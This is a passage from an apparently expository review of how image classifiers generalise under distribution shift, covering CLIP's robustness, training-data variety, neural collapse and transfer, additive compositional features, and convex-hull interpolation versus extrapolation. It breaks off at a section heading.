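CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training with a contrastive loss makes each image's feature vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's. It needs no labelled ImageNet images for this. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost 12. CLIP models also lost much less on sketches and on objects photographed from odd angles.

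CLIP may owe this success to better representations, in which a dog's features depend little on whether the image is a photograph or a drawing, or to a training set so varied that drawings of dogs are no longer a new condition. CLIP should stay robust on styles missing from its training data if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of language in training, they matched 463,622 ImageNet photographs with the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users gave them. They trained one network on the photographs with these captions,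 as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with class labels. The CLIP-style network fell roughly on the line of ordinary ImageNet models, so the captions added little or no robustness.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied collection of 15 million web images but removing the language model. They trained a network first on the images alone, then with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Fang and colleagues conclude that the varied training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied images that nobody has labelled.

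The caption experiment was small by CLIP's standards, and its best model reached only 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The experiment could therefore have missed a benefit of language that appears only with much more data. More importantly, its conclusion is consistent with variety teaching a network to ignore style or just supplying examples of every style in the test.

Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from not being specially adapted to the old test. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version without further training. These networks did not follow the usual line relating accuracy on the two tests. Their accuracies were closer to equal, though still lower on the new images.

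### Taking the drawings out

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the two readings by removing one kind of image from the training data. They sorted LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into photographs and "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. They labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, keeping only images that the classifiers assigned with about 98 per cent precision. At least 7.9 per cent of the 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 per cent of ImageNet's training set.

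They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of about 57 million images. They also removed renditions from the photograph test sets and photographs from the rendition test sets, then tested the models on both.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs, % | Accuracy on renditions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

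Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The sorting had also discarded many ambiguous images, such as collages, but that cannot be the main reason for the fall, because replacing some photographs with renditions undid it. The ratio between the first two rows was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone are less likely to close the gap.

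In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. This seemed to support the explanation that CLIP learns better representations. But at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining training images were renditions, so the model had still seen plenty of drawings.

On this evidence, CLIP's success with drawings comes largely, but not entirely, from training on drawings. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so features learned from photographs help somewhat in recognising drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. On shifted tests of photographs, including ImageNetV2, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. That result does not favour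 either reading, since 57 million web photographs probably include many of the viewpoints and backgrounds in those tests.

### Varying the styles and classes in training

Removing all renditions at once does not test whether training on some styles helps a model classify images in another. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles from DomainNet, which depicts the same classes in clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same classes in the same style. The table gives the results for sketches.

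| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches, % |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| The four other styles | 30.1 |
| The four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| All five styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3 |

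Training on a variety of styles helps even when the tested style is not among them. Adding four other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5 to 30.1 per cent, which closed 43 per cent of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the test classes. This is the best evidence here that variety improves representations, although the added styles included clipart and doodles, which have a good deal in common with sketches. A few styles slightly lowered accuracy on the tested one.

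Kempf and colleagues also found that training on sketches of some classes made the models slightly worse at recognising sketches of other classes. They suspected that the models had learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes seen as sketches in training, since the models had to choose among all the DomainNet classes but had seen sketches of only some. To test this, they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 9 points, as the table shows, which supports their suspicion. Training on a new condition with only some classes can therefore be worse than not training on it at all, if the model learns to associate the condition with those classes.

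Training on a variety of styles was not enough for a model to recognise doodles of every class. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7 per cent of doodles of those classes, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles of the rest. The doodles formed a separate group in feature space, perhaps because half of their captions named the style. When Kempf and colleagues removed the style from the captions, the doodles moved closer to other images of their class, but accuracy on the classes not seen as doodles fell to 0.7 per cent. In the middle layers, the network still processed doodles with fewer of the neurons that it used for other styles. Images of different styles can therefore be close together at the last layer even though the network has not learned a shared way to recognise them.

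Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These benefited from more varied data too, but CLIP was consistently more robust. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's richer captions. Language may therefore contribute more than Fang and colleagues found, though both groups consider the data the main factor.

### Architecture, size and training method

A network's design also affects its accuracy under changed conditions, though less than the range of its training data does. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Within a family of designs, accuracy varied by an average of 1.39 points on ordinary ImageNet images, but by an average of 3.80 points and up to 11.85 on the shifted tests. Networks with longer feature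 vectors generally did better on the shifted tests.

Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy is not a very good guide to accuracy on shifted data. This contradicts accuracy on the line less than it seems to, because a line can predict the order of models almost perfectly when they span 60 points of accuracy, but small departures from the line decide the ranking when they differ by only one point. Ho and colleagues also extracted their 3,000 networks from three large networks with shared weights instead of training each one separately, so the 3,000 were not independent.

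Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, varied the strength of the shift. They used an image generator with an adjustable control to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes in 14 altered conditions, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style, at five levels of severity. They then measured how much accuracy each of more than 40 classifiers lost, as a share of what AlexNet lost:

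| Classifier | Loss relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer, basic training | 0.93 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network | 0.69 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 0.64 |
| Vision transformer, modern training (DeiT3) | 0.61 |
| VMamba, a state-space network | 0.57 |

All six trained on the same ImageNet images and have similar numbers of parameters. The three transformers share essentially the same architecture, yet their results cover almost the whole range, so the training method had about as much influence as the architecture. Pretraining a transformer on a larger labelled collection gave 0.72, a smaller improvement than pretraining without labels on the original images. Larger versions of DeiT3 generally lost less, from 0.75 for the smallest to 0.57 and 0.58 for the two largest. However, they were also more accurate to begin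 with, and this measure, unlike effective robustness, does not correct for that.

A single score also hides changes in the models' ranking. The basic vision transformer was the best of the compared architectures on mild versions of the painting style but fell behind on strong ones. Some failures may be partly due to the labels. Many models failed abruptly at one level of the cartoon style, possibly because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is a reasonable label for a cartoon of a dog.

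### Whether the clusters reveal the failure

People who use a classifier under new conditions usually have no labels for the new images, so they want to estimate its accuracy from its outputs alone. One method groups the new images by predicted class and measures the distance from each group's centre to the centre of all the feature vectors. If well-separated clusters were a sign of correct predictions, larger distances should mean higher accuracy.

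*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with nine others, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods worked well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur but generally failed on natural shifts. The distance between clusters can fail in this way because the clusters stay just as far apart if a network places every sketch of a dog in the middle of its "cat" cluster.

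## New classes and new combinations

A network has no output for classes missing from its training data, so researchers test it on new classes by training a linear probe on its feature vectors for labelled examples of those classes. The transfer error is the share of further examples that the probe gets wrong. The probe can succeed only if the feature vectors preserve differences between the new classes that weren't needed to predict the network's own labels.

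### What compression can destroy

New classes may depend on differences that were useless for the old labels, such as those between dog breeds in a network that only separates dogs from cats. Hui and colleagues' experiments with coarse labels pointed to this risk.

Shrinking a cluster does not by itself erase the differences within it. For example, one feature, x₁, might separate dogs from cats while another, x₂, separates the breeds. If training turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0.01x₂), a probe can still tell the breeds apart by giving the second feature a weight 100 times as large, but no probe can do so if training turns it into (x₁, 0). In practice, a direction that has shrunk a lot is also hard to use, because weight decay and short training keep the probe's weights small. The number of directions that remain usable can therefore matter more than the cluster's overall size.

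Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) described a loss of this kind in *The Tunnel Effect*. In their account, the early layers of a deep network make the training classes linearly separable, and the later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compress the result. Probes for new classes get worse deeper into the tunnel. According to Chou and colleagues, the numerical rank of the new images' features falls along with probe performance. This rank counts the directions whose variance is at least a small fraction of the largest variance. With a threshold of one thousandth, variances of 1, 0.2, 0.005 and 0.0001 give a rank of 3.

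### Detection against transfer

Tight clusters should make it easier to detect images that belong to no known class, because they leave more empty space for unfamiliar images to fall in. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that one set of features cannot work well for both detecting unfamiliar images and transfer learning. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and gave each network two sets of features.

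The encoder supplies the features for new classes. Its training includes a penalty equal to the average, over the batch, of minus the logarithm of the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch. Halving all these distances adds 0.69 to the penalty, so it would grow without limit if every class collapsed to a point. The projector follows the encoder and has two layers whose fixed weights have the symmetry of a simplex, which strengthens collapse before the final classifier.

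Harun and colleagues measure detection by setting a threshold that 95 per cent of images from the familiar classes pass. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, so an uninformative score would have an error of 95 per cent. The table gives averages over eight image sets.

| Network and layer | Variability within classes | Transfer error, % | Detection error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
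| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer), encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In every network, the more collapsed layer was better at detecting unfamiliar images and worse at transfer. Even so, in the ViT-Tiny it classified more than four in five unfamiliar images as familiar.

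The comparison does not isolate collapse as the cause. The projector computes its output from the encoder's, so its output cannot contain any information that the encoder's lacks, and its designers meant it to impede transfer. The link between collapse and transfer is weaker across whole networks. An ordinary ViT-Tiny, with neither penalty nor projector, had a transfer error of 52.7 per cent, practically the same as the encoder's, although its variability was less than half the encoder's.

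VGG17 improved on its ordinary version by 7.7 points, but much of that gain came from another change. Harun and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch, with a method that treats each image separately. An encoder with the new method but no penalty had a variability of 1.3 and a transfer error of 44.6 per cent, while one with the penalty and batch normalisation had a variability of 1.4 and an error of 52.0 per cent. Their errors differed by more than 7 points despite almost the same degree of collapse, so collapse can be only part of the explanation.

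### Predicting transfer from the old classes

Chou and colleagues compared networks instead of layers. They asked whether they could use the geometry of the old classes to predict which network will transfer best to new classes, before anyone has collected images of the new ones.

Nine convolutional networks from five families, trained on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers and a grid of learning rates and weight decays, all had training accuracies above 99 per cent and test accuracies between 88 and 95 per cent. But their probes for the classes of CIFAR-100 differed widely in accuracy. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility, two of the quantities in the capacity formula, consistently transferred better. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted transfer only weakly and inconsistently. Numerical rank and the usual measure of neural collapse were also less reliable than effective dimension and utility,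 though numerical rank failed in only a few cases.

A simpler measure, the participation ratio, also predicted transfer well. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of a class along its principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and 100/82, or about 1.2, for variances of 9 and 1. It ignores the other classes, so its success suggests that much of the signal comes from how many directions each class varies in.

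The rule that higher effective dimension goes with better transfer can apply only to networks that have already learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and transfer badly. This limit also helps reconcile the rule with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that networks with lower intrinsic dimension made fewer errors on familiar classes. Compression may help with the old labels up to a point, then start to remove information that new labels need. Chou and colleagues call this over-compression. They hypothesise that highly compressed networks rely on a few overspecialised features, much as in shortcut learning, but none of their experiments varied the dimension alone.

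### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from a public repository that offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Their rule selects a set only if its effective dimension and utility are both higher than the other set's by more than the measurement error. They then trained probes on nine other image datasets, including pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

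The rule correctly predicted the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. The comparisons cover the 14 architectures in the paper's table, although the number given in its text is 15. Some differences are large. For one version of RegNet, a family of convolutional networks, the newer weights scored 2.7 points higher on ImageNet but 13.8 points lower on aircraft.

| Architecture | Effective dimension, older and newer | ImageNet accuracy, % | Aircraft accuracy, % | Correct predictions |
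|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (16GF) | 10.5, 8.8 | 80.1, 82.7 | 41.8, 28.0 | 6 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.2, 10.6 | 78.5, 81.6 | 27.6, 28.0 | 8 of 9 |
| Vision transformer B/16 | 9.6, 8.9 | 81.9, 85.3 | 43.1, 50.1 | 7 of 9 |
| Vision transformer L/16 | 9.6, 6.5 | 85.2, 88.1 | 45.5, 55.8 | 4 of 9 |
| Vision transformer H/14 | 9.9, 8.3 | 85.7, 88.6 | 46.9, 55.2 | 1 of 9 |

The rule failed on the two largest vision transformers. The L/16 model had the sharpest fall in dimension of all 14 architectures, yet its accuracy on plant and animal species rose from 58.4 to 66.2 per cent. The transformer comparisons also differed from the others in how the weights were trained. In the set treated as older, ImageNet training adjusted only a final linear classifier on top of a network pretrained on other images, while in the other set it adjusted the whole network. Without the three transformers, the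 rule held in 80 of 99 comparisons.

Chou and colleagues compare their 73 per cent with 37 per cent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but the lower figure appears to cover all 180 comparisons. On the 126 behind the 73 per cent, choosing by accuracy would have been right in 40, or 32 per cent. Always choosing the older weights, which the rule favoured for 13 of the 14 architectures, is a much tougher baseline. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 without any measurement, so the geometry added seven correct predictions. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so the comparisons are far from independent. The test gives strong evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can come with worse transfer, but only modest evidence that geometry identifies when this happens. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments support the geometry better.

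Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, so effective dimension and utility are not special. The advantage of the better features shrank when Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars. Both sets of features ended at similar accuracy, though the older set sometimes learned faster.

The rule did not hold for familiar classes under changed conditions. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog or other corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though not a reliable one. A network can therefore compress its classes in a way that barely affects its accuracy on foggy photographs of dogs but discards information a probe would need to recognise a new kind of animal.

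### Features that add up

New combinations pose a different problem, because the network has seen every part before. Suppose images vary in colour, shape and size, with ten values of each. There are 1,000 combinations, and training may include only a few of them. Features are additive if the vector for each combination is a sum with one term per attribute:

h(red, square, small) = u(red) + u(square) + u(small).

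Thirty vectors then describe all 1,000 combinations, but only 28 need to be independent. Adding the same vector to all ten colour vectors and subtracting it from all ten shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged, and the same is true for colours and sizes. One base vector and nine differences for each of the three attributes are therefore enough, for a total of 1 + 3 × 9 = 28.

Additivity also determines where unseen combinations lie. With size held constant, a blue circle's features equal those of a blue square plus those of a red circle minus those of a red square. If those three sets of features are (1, 2), (4, 0) and (1, 0), the blue circle must be at (4, 2).

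Neural collapse would destroy this structure in a network that treated each combination as a separate class. All 1,000 class means would be equally far apart, so small red squares would be no closer to small red circles than to large blue triangles. The means would also need 999 dimensions instead of 28.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied which training data lead networks to learn additive features. Each experiment used two attributes with n values each. Each value appeared in only k combinations during training, and the test used the remaining combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, a network sees 8 of the 16 combinations during training. The researchers could add more images of the same eight combinations by changing the position or angle.

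ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch got better at recognising unseen combinations of attribute values when the training data had more values per attribute or showed each value in more combinations. More images of the same combinations did not help. The features changed along with the accuracy. When the data had little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With moderate variety, they could tell the values apart, but the features were not additive. Additive features appeared only when variety was high.

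This fits CLIP's failure to recognise doodles of classes whose doodles were missing from its training data, even after it had trained on doodles of other classes. It also suggests that training on a large collection may not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

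Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best point in each training run, which overstates the networks' accuracy but makes their failures more convincing. They also used simple images with a single object, so their results may not carry over directly to crowded photographs.

They prove that if features are additive, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to generalise perfectly to the rest. The sums above suggest why, but they work only if shared values connect the training combinations. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. Every value then appears in two combinations, but no sum of training combinations gives a red triangle.

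### Why the components should be perpendicular

Additive features do not ensure that a classifier trained in the usual way will label unseen combinations correctly. Suppose red squares are at (0, 0), blue squares at (1, 0) and red circles at (−1, 1). Changing a square to a circle adds (−1, 1), so blue circles are at (0, 1). The maximum-margin border between blue and red for the three training combinations is the line where the first feature equals 0.5, which puts blue circles on the red side. If the change from square to circle had added (0, 1) instead, at right angles to the change in colour, blue circles would be at (1, 1), on the correct side.

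In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that both properties are necessary. They freeze the network, train linear classifiers for the attributes on various sets of combinations, and impose three conditions:

- **Divisibility:** the feature space has a region for every combination of values.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all the combinations correctly.
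- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

They prove that, when every attribute has two values, these conditions hold if and only if the features are additive and the changes due to different attributes are at right angles.

The proof is easiest to follow for training sets that contain one combination, the anchor, and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. Soudry and colleagues showed that training with cross-entropy leads to the maximum-margin border. Only one training combination differs from the anchor in colour, so it is alone on its side of the colour border and must lie exactly on the margin. Any combination can be the lone one if the anchor is chosen to suit. Stability means that the border is the same for every anchor, so every combination lies exactly on the margin, and changing the shape cannot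 affect the colour score.

The maximum-margin border is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two groups it separates. Uselis and colleagues compare two training sets whose anchors differ only in colour, and show that this shortest line must join those two anchors. Changing the colour therefore always adds the same vector, in the direction of the colour classifier's weights, so the features are additive. This vector leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is perpendicular to the shape classifier's weights, and therefore to the vector that changing the shape adds.

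### How much depends on stability

Perfect accuracy does not require exact stability, which is a very strong condition. For example, if red squares are at (0, 0), blue squares at (1, 0), red circles at (0, 1) and blue circles at (1.1, 1.1), the features are not additive, because additivity would put blue circles at (1, 1). Yet maximum-margin classifiers trained on any three of the four combinations label the fourth correctly for both colour and shape. The borders tilt slightly between training sets, which violates stability but causes no errors. The title's claim that generalisation "requires" this geometry is therefore too strong if generalisation only means labelling correctly. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions.

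Other premises of the proof also differ from practice. It gives each combination a single feature vector, but photographs of red cars differ in many ways. It assumes that the classifiers have reached the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches extremely slowly. It also assumes that the classifiers are retrained on many different training sets while the network stays fixed, but developers usually train the network itself once, on one collection. Perpendicular components are a natural extension to attributes with more than two values, but the theorem does not cover that case.

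A list of attributes also leaves out relations. A picture of a cat on a person and a picture of a person on a cat contain the same objects, so adding one vector per object gives the same sum for both. Features could satisfy the theorem perfectly for the objects and still not show which one is on top.

### What pretrained networks have

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing networks come to this geometry. They tested CLIP, the similar image-and-text model SigLIP, and DINO, which trains on images without labels, using controlled images of animals, simple shapes and other objects. They estimated the vector for each value by averaging the features of all images that share it, then measured the share of the variation in the features that sums of these vectors explain. A share of 1 means perfect additivity. The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between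 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the images.

The components came closer to being perpendicular than to being additive. Changes in different attributes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. In an untrained network the average was 0.32, or about 71 degrees.

Attributes with a natural order, such as size, usually took up no more than four directions, and often two or fewer. A linear classifier can work with just one. If ten sizes lie along a line at positions 1 to 10, and size j has the score 2jz − j² at position z, the size nearest to z gets the highest score. At z = 3, the scores for sizes 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. Uselis and colleagues prove that k attributes need at least k dimensions, however many values each has. For example, three two-valued attributes need more than two dimensions because they have eight combinations, and three lines divide a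 plane into at most seven regions. The figure of 28 is a minimum only if each value's score must take one fixed level when the value is present and another when it is absent.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on another tenth. Networks with more additive features were more accurate on the new combinations in all three image sets, and the same trend appeared when text prompts replaced the trained probes. This agrees with the theory but is not a strong test of it, since a better network might have both higher additivity and higher accuracy for other reasons. Uselis and colleagues also project the features onto the directions that the probes use before measuring additivity, which may create some of the correlation.

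## Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics of neural networks often say that the networks only interpolate between their training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reply that networks almost never interpolate on images. Both claims can be true, because "interpolation" has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of interpolation

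In learning theory, a network interpolates its training data if it fits every example. The networks that memorised random labels did this, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

Interpolation, in the geometric sense, means that a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points. The hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The hull of three points in a plane is the triangle with those points as corners. A point lies outside the hull exactly when a hyperplane can separate it from all the training points.

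The third meaning concerns movement along a learned data manifold. Pictures of a mug on a turntable form a curve, on which the picture taken at 45 degrees lies between those taken at 0 and 90 degrees. Averaging those two pictures would instead show two faint, overlapping mugs.

A circle shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a million training points lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A new point on the circle is at most about 0.000003 from the nearest training point, and it lies between two of them along the curve. But it is outside the convex hull, however many training points there are, because the hull is a polygon whose edges lie inside the circle.

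Arguments about interpolation and extrapolation go wrong when they switch between meanings of these terms. A network that fits all its training examples may still receive new inputs that do not lie between them. A test image outside the hull may still come from the training distribution, so it does not show that the network can cope with unfamiliar conditions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, avoid this confusion by reserving "extrapolation" for inputs that the training distribution could not have produced. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the term in another sense, in which the hull contains mixtures of whole training distributions instead of averages of data points.

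### The convex-hull argument

Balestriero and colleagues use the geometric meaning of interpolation and distinguish it from fitting every training example. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of any training set of realistic size. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and outside if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

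This threshold is far too low for a typical new point. A point at distance r from the centre can be in the hull only if at least one training point is at least r from the centre, measured along the same direction. In 100 dimensions, half the points in the ball have r above 0.993, and the region at least that far out in a given direction holds only about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶ of the ball's volume. It would take more than 10⁹⁵ training points to expect one there. A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies to a much weaker event, in which at least one of the N points lies in the hull of the others. The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, at least for balls.

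They also ran tests on data that, like images, does not fill a ball evenly. When the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. When the data filled a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed. Whether new points fall inside the hull therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, rather than on the data's intrinsic dimension.

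In tests on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet that cropped each image to its centre or shrank the whole image, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of pixels increased. The share became negligible long before the images reached full size.

Learned features gave much the same result. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet turned each image into 512 features, from which the researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. With 10 features, 90 per cent of ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. An image outside the hull on 30 features is also outside it on all 512, because a weighted average that matched the image on every feature would also match it on those 30. An untrained ResNet-18 gave 91, 30 and 3 per cent, so training had not moved the test images into the hull.

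Networks classify most test images correctly even though nearly all of these images lie outside the convex hull of the training data. This is good evidence that hull membership does not explain generalisation, but it does not show that networks generalise broadly. The original ImageNet test images, the harder re-collected ones and sketches of the same objects are probably almost all outside the hull, yet accuracy differs greatly between the three sets.

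### Distance from the hull

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of its training set. In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull in pixel space, while pairs of training images were 4,838 apart on average and 13,621 apart at most.

Yousefzadeh describes the test images as "considerably" outside the hull, but he considers the extrapolation only moderate because random points would be much farther away. Moving an image to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the gap is more than noise. He distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond it, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. This distinction is more useful than whether an image is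 inside or outside the hull, but he acknowledges that pixel distance is too poor a guide to separate the two kinds of extrapolation.

He also found that all the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull in the 64 features of a trained ResNet, and he concludes that there is no trace of a low-dimensional manifold on which the network interpolates. This doesn't follow, because he conflates the hull and manifold meanings of interpolation. New points on the circle are also outside the hull, yet they lie between training points on a one-dimensional manifold.

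### Interpolation on a manifold

François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* uses "interpolation" in the manifold sense. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning's summary of one of the book's chapters, contrasts the two kinds of interpolation using handwritten digits. Every point on the manifold of digits is a valid digit, but the average of two digits usually is not. According to the summary, deep networks generalise by interpolating on such a manifold, so they can only handle inputs very close to their training data.

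The hull measurements do not contradict this account, but the account is hard to test because it does not define "very close" exactly.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the manifold account quantitatively. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder to compress the activity of those units into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. A narrow layer of 4 to 8 numbers was enough to keep the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged when he fed the reconstructed activity back into it. In the space of those 4 to 8 numbers, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

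This result counters the claim that interpolation is impossible in every space a network uses, but it does little to explain why the networks were right. With tens of thousands of training points in 4 dimensions, a new point from the same distribution will usually be inside the hull, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. A nonlinear reduction can also move points from outside a hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but eight popular reduction methods produced two-dimensional pictures in which many corners appeared to lie inside it.

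Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier was right much better than hull membership did. He could compare images inside and outside the hull because, with 16 numbers in the narrow layer, only about half the test images were inside it. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, and one just outside the hull but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly. The pattern held for most of his networks, though some distance measures gave different results for the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly.

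Distance from the training images is therefore a better guide to generalisation than their convex hull when new images come from the training distribution. It may be a poor guide for other kinds of images, because distance is measured between the network's own features, and a sketch that the network misplaces can be close to many training images of the wrong class.

### Straight lines beyond the data

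None of the three meanings determines what a network outputs far from its training data. In a network with ReLU units, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and the input itself otherwise, so the network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input moves outwards in a fixed direction, it eventually crosses the last border between regions, and the output then changes at a constant rate.

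Xu and colleagues show that a network's output becomes nearly linear a short distance outside the training data. They prove this for two-layer networks in an idealised setting with infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range almost perfectly.

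Suppose a ReLU network learns f(x) = x² from examples between −3 and 3. If it joins the points of the curve at whole numbers with straight lines, its error in that range is at most 0.25. Its last line runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9) with a slope of 5, so at x = 10 the network outputs 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, while the correct value is 100. With a joint every 0.1, the largest error in the training range falls to 0.0025, but the output at 10 only rises to 50.3. Even a network that fit the curve perfectly up to 3 would continue along the line 6x − 9, which gives 51 at x = 10.

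In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on this function, each with a different activation function. The ReLU network continued in straight lines, as expected. The network with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 at one end and 23 at the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but the network's output grew in both because it contained units facing each way. At x = 200, its output was about 1,100, while the correct value was 40,000.

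ReLU networks can extrapolate accurately when the true function is made of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network can learn from a range around zero and extend beyond that range with almost no error. However, the training range must include every bend. If it covers only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function, the training data contain no information about the other bends.

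In more dimensions, extrapolation also depends on which directions the training data cover. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised networks learn a linear function everywhere if there are enough training points and they cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions much worse when one input never changed in training, or when several inputs were always positive.

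### Exactness as a condition for generalising

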